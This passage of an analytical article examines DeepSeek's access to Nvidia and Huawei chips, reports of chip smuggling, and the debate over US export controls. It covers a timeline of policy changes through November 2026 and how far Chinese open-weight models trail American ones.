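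On December 10, 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model with several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that had been smuggled. It cited six unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate such a scheme and called it far-fetched, but promised to pursue any tip. Six sources are a lot for a story like this, and several thousand chips would be a bigger cluster than the one that trained V3. But nobody has published a document or photograph that would settle the matter. The report also concerns a later model, so even if it is entirely correct, it does not show that DeepSeek used smuggled chips for V3 and R1, the models that made it famous.

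### The attempt to use Huawei's chips

DeepSeek also tried to reduce its need for Nvidia chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after it released R1. According to the report, persistent technical problems stopped DeepSeek from training a new model on them, and it went back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Huawei's for running the model. Huang and Qu gave a broadly consistent account in January 2026, reporting that DeepSeek had found the results from Chinese chips unacceptable. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

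The split between training and use continued with V4. DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks with an early version to adapt its software, but did not give Nvidia or AMD the same chance, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, which cites Reuters. This helps explain how V4 could run on Huawei's processors when it came out in April 2026, but it is little evidence of which chips DeepSeek used to train the model.

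In June, the Shenzhen government made a more ambitious claim, reported by James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. It said a team led by Huawei had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's model. If accurate, this is real progress for Huawei, because the work involves the whole model. Pretraining is still a much larger task, and took nearly all of V3's GPU-hours.

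DeepSeek, already a Huawei customer, is also working with the company on the design of future AI chips, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*.

### What Liang told investors

The most detailed description of DeepSeek's chips comes from the transcript of Liang's meeting with investors in May 2026. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript, according to a notice on the Chinese text on the financial site Gelonghui. Bloomberg had not verified it, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026). But the same report cites people who said DeepSeek had suspended a new round of fundraising partly because Liang was frustrated by online accounts of what he had told investors, which suggests the leak was close to the truth. The transcript is also full of transcription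 errors, so its general claims are more reliable than any single number.

In it, Liang says DeepSeek has computing power equal to about 20,000 "H" cards, apparently meaning H100s or similar chips. Most had arrived in the previous month or two, and more machines were on the way, "basically all" of them from Nvidia. DeepSeek could have obtained such chips without smuggling, because President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the United States would permit licensed sales of the H200, a more capable relative of the H100.

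If Liang's figure is right, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H100s at the start of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate from a year earlier, in which the Hopper chips would come to about 24,500 H100s by the firm's arithmetic, and even harder to reconcile with Wang's claim. Some of the gap could come from H20s that DeepSeek ordered but never received, or from chips that belonged to High-Flyer. Liang was also asking investors for money to buy hardware, which gave him a reason to stress how little he had. But a moderator asked the investors not to pass on sensitive details, including the number of cards, which makes it less likely that Liang chose the figure for public effect.

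Liang was fairly optimistic about Huawei's technology. He expected developers to accept within a year that its software was good enough, partly because DeepSeek now writes its low-level programs in TileLang, a programming language that makes them easier to move from Nvidia's chips to others. He thought four of Huawei's new 950 chips could do the work of one top Nvidia chip, about two years later. But Huawei could not make enough of them. It had allotted DeepSeek 16,000, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and enough to train a current-generation model but not the next. He estimated that DeepSeek would need 200,000 to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. Two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* gave a compatible account, saying Liang told investors to expect Huawei's training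 chips from as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

Liang's most widely noticed remark was that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", in the translation in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. He was explaining why the large Chinese internet companies needed Huawei more than DeepSeek did, and he said DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to help Huawei develop its software and gain users. In the original Chinese, he did not specify which rules he meant. The natural reading is American export controls, although the Chinese authorities had also discouraged companies from buying certain Nvidia chips. Liang said DeepSeek could buy such chips, but he did not say how many it had bought or whether it had trained any model on them.

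## What did the episode show about export controls on AI chips?

Lin and Chin, not Huang, covered the policy dispute for The Wall Street Journal in "DeepSeek Scrambles U.S.-China Tech War". Mint reprinted the article three days after Nvidia's fall as *Unexpected success of DeepSeek scrambles U.S.-China technology war* (Lin and Chin, 2025). They compared DeepSeek to a Rorschach test because people saw in it what they already believed. The Biden administration had blocked the sale of advanced chips and other know-how that could strengthen China's military and surveillance, while letting most other business continue. It called this approach "small yard, high fence".

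One camp said DeepSeek had used flaws in the export controls to accumulate chips it should never have had, and wanted tougher controls. The other said the controls pushed China to innovate while depriving American companies of revenue, a view the Chinese government shared. Its newspaper Global Times likened restricting hardware to damming a large river while overlooking the streams that feed it.

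### The case for the controls

Gregory Allen defended the controls at length in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. He conceded that the 2022 rules had failed. US officials had expected Chinese buyers to be stuck with the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a better chip that complied. They did not know that Nvidia could slow the links of a finished A100 by blowing tiny fuses built into it. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022 but did not change the rules until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion, though not all of them were AI chips.

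DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s from that period. Allen therefore sees V3 as a late result of the first rules and little evidence about the second. This is reasonable, since chips work for years after a sale. Allen cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power used in AI grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, if a company level with the leaders stopped getting chips, the leaders would have 4.6 times its computing power after one year and about 21 times after two. DeepSeek was never cut off so completely, because it could buy H20s, and Allen's industry sources said large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024.

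Supporters can use the argument that export controls delay China to explain away any Chinese success, so a fair test needs a prediction. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made one in the essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", published two days after the market fall. According to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, Amodei thought DeepSeek had come "close to the performance of U.S. models 7-10 months older", and believed that the controls were slowing Chinese companies. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes his prediction that several companies could make good reasoning models for the moment, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as developers spent more on training them. Amodei expected the most capable future systems to need millions of chips, which China would struggle to get if the controls held.

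Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei had a commercial interest in the controls. He had called for stronger ones before R1 made DeepSeek famous. Researchers outside the industry also favored better rules. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from RAND, used the $5.6 million training run to argue for "smarter" controls.

### The case against

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued the opposite on the same day as Amodei. It said that engineers in China were finding ways to do more with limited computing resources, so controls meant to impede Chinese AI might be accelerating it. It also warned that broad controls could reduce American companies' sales abroad and do little for American leadership. The law professor Angela Zhang, whom Allen quotes, called China's efficiency gains a direct response to the restrictions.

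Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was blunter, telling reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that the export controls had been a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and that the controls had energized Chinese competitors and brought them government support. Nvidia wanted to sell those chips, and a policy designed to stop sales has not failed just because Nvidia lost market share. The point about competitors is more serious, because Huawei could eventually supply the chips that Nvidia is barred from selling. Allen worried about this too, and said the controls would succeed only if Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, failed to provide a viable alternative.

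Allen disputed the claim that scarcity led to efficiency. He argued that every leading laboratory was already trying to use chips more efficiently to save money, and that High-Flyer had worked on fast computing before the controls existed. He is right about efficiency in general, but some of DeepSeek's methods, such as limiting each token to four servers, made sense mainly because the H800's links were slow. Allen accepts that scarcity influenced which methods the company pursued.

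His second reply was that critics never ask how far China would have got without the controls. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at CSIS, said that if DeepSeek had more compute, "God knows how capable they would be". The question is fair, but nobody can observe how China would have progressed without the controls.

The third argument concerned supply. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so a chip it did not sell in China went to a customer elsewhere, usually an American one. During the shortage, the controls therefore cost Nvidia less than the sales it lost in China, and they directly helped American AI companies. This argument weakens as supply catches up with demand.

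Liang gave supporters of the controls useful evidence before the dispute began. In July 2024 he told an interviewer that DeepSeek's problem was chip bans, not money, and he had little reason to make American policy look effective. His remark shows that the controls burdened DeepSeek, but they may also have made its engineers more inventive.

Allen also reports that Liang blamed the restrictions for Chinese companies needing two to four times as much compute to get the same results. In the 2024 interview, which Schneider and colleagues translated, Liang gave those numbers but a different reason. He estimated that China's best models needed twice the compute because of their structure and training methods, and double that because they learned less from their data, a gap that better chips would not have closed.

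### Does efficiency make chips matter less?

A simple model helps to separate the two sides' claims. Suppose that

effective compute = number of chips × efficiency.

Suppose an American company has 100,000 chips and a Chinese company has 10,000 of the same kind. If they are equally efficient, the American company has ten times the effective compute. If the Chinese company then invents a method that triples its efficiency and keeps it secret, the American lead shrinks to 3.3 times. If it publishes the method and the American company adopts it, both companies' effective compute triples and the lead returns to tenfold.

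DeepSeek published its methods in detail, and Allen reports that American companies were already using them. The leading American companies publish much less, so they can learn from DeepSeek more easily than DeepSeek can learn from them. However, they would gain less than DeepSeek from methods designed for slow links. On the whole, the model supports Allen and Amodei's position, and a Chinese company's efficiency is no reason to think that chips have stopped mattering.

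The result changes if the government wants to keep China below a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves about threefold a year. If training a model with some dangerous ability takes 20,000 chips today, it will take about 6,700 next year and 2,200 the year after. A control that holds a country to 2,000 chips would delay such a model by only about two years. The control becomes steadily less effective for this goal as training methods improve, whoever invents them.

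*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, described two effects of greater compute efficiency before DeepSeek became famous. The performance effect is that companies with the most compute can use better methods to reach new capabilities. The access effect is that more companies can reach existing capabilities. V3 is a clear example of the access effect. It is much weaker evidence against the performance effect, because American companies could use the same savings to train better models.

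The controls were originally meant both to preserve the US lead in AI and to limit China's military use of it. A lead depends on how the two countries compare, but a military may need only a model that is good enough for a particular task.

### The compute needed to serve users

AI companies need chips to answer users' questions as well as to train models. After its app became popular, DeepSeek had outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely. OpenAI, by comparison, was serving 400 million people a week. The two explanations could both be true, and DeepSeek has published nothing that would settle the question.

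Even if Allen is right, a chip shortage at DeepSeek did not stop people from using its models. Anyone with suitable chips could download R1 and run it, and Allen notes that the price of renting H100s from Amazon rose as customers did so. Chinese companies could also still buy the H20, which was fairly good at running models. Export controls can limit how many people a country's companies serve, but they do so less when they allow the sale of chips suited to running models.

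### What Washington did next

US policy then changed direction several times, sometimes within months.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
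| Summer 2025 | The administration agrees to let H20 sales resume, in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that the United States will permit licensed H200 sales |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins to judge H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts remote access to chips, and Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China |

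The AI Diffusion Rule came out before R1, so it was not a response to it. The rule divided the world into tiers and added controls on the weights, or parameters, of some AI models. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule that month after protests from industry and allied governments, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.

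The H200 decision was a larger concession than the H20 decision. The H200 has faster links and memory than the H800 and the same performance score, about 15,800, which is nearly seven times the H20's. The United States was therefore willing to license a better chip in 2026 than the one it had banned in 2023, although by then American companies had the even faster Blackwell chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows an exporter to ship to China at most half as many units of a chip as it ships to American customers. The exporter must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders, which addresses Allen's point about supply, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first. These conditions could preserve an American lead in total compute, but they would do little to keep China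 below a fixed level of capability.

The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, then told analysts on November 17, 2026 that it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip sold for $30,000, those sales would equal about 80,000 H200s, or four times the compute that Liang had said DeepSeek possessed in May. For a company of DeepSeek's size, one quarter of legal sales could matter more than years of smuggling.

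### The rule on remote access

The newest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had reminded them in May, but a Chinese company could still rent someone else's chips. Concern about this grew in November after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that US policymakers were scrutinising Alice Huang, of the Chinese company Megaspeed, as a potential Chinese government asset. She reportedly helped broker $12 billion of chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have reached China.

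A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of total performance. An H800 has about 15,800 points. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres count together, and centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

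The limit of twelve million points is equivalent to about 760 H800s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 would be well over it, while the 512 chips that trained R1 would be well under. But 760 H800s could have completed V3's training run in about five months instead of two. So the limit is a serious obstacle to training the largest models of 2026, but a minor one to repeating what DeepSeek did in 2024. It restricts serving users less than it restricts training, because serving can be spread over several unconnected data centres.

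### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap appears to have shrunk, although Amodei's prediction implied that it would grow. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match the scores of the best closed models. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind.

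Other measures give a similar gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's average of about four months and calculates 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete. By the second measure, downloadable models were also improving faster. Mozilla promotes open software, but its result is close to Epoch AI's.

Raschka's figures count against the claim that controls would soon leave Chinese companies far behind, but they are a less direct test of the controls than they seem. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although no export rule limits Amazon's access to chips. The figures therefore reflect what companies choose to build and release as well as how much compute they have. Chinese companies had also bought H200s legally during 2026, so the gap does not show what strict and steady controls would have achieved.

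Benchmarks may also make the followers look closer than they are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn that each benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one set of tests cannot measure the gap fairly over several years. They still think Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that people pay Anthropic for, and say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. By their account, Chinese models became more useful after January 2025, even though their releases caused less alarm.

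The effective-compute model suggests that chip counts leave out a lot. If efficiency and computing resources still grow at the rates Allen cited, effective compute increases almost fourteenfold a year, and a lag of 93 days corresponds to only a twofold lead in effective compute. The American lead in chips is probably much larger. Liang put DeepSeek's stock at the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s in May 2026, whereas a single cluster at Elon Musk's company xAI had 200,000 H100s early in 2025. Followers may be saving compute by copying known methods or through distillation, which export controls on chips do little to prevent. American companies may also be using much of their compute to serve customers or train models they have not released.

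### DeepSeek's search for money

DeepSeek's finances have changed considerably since Liang said that money was not the problem. The company completed its first outside funding round in June 2026 at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). On October 22, Gonzalez reported in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (2026) that it had raised around $15 billion more, in one of China's largest financing rounds ever. The same day, Global Times described the round as still days from completion, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the likely investors. DeepSeek did not comment.

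The funding round was mainly for computing power, and DeepSeek is reportedly building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. The sum is about 2,700 times the $5.6 million training figure that made the company famous, which fits the argument that cheaper training leads developers to train larger models rather than buy fewer chips. The round is weaker evidence about the export controls, because investors evidently expected DeepSeek to find chips but could have been counting on Nvidia, Huawei or rented machines abroad. Within a month, Nvidia had stopped shipping its H200s and Washington had restricted such rentals.
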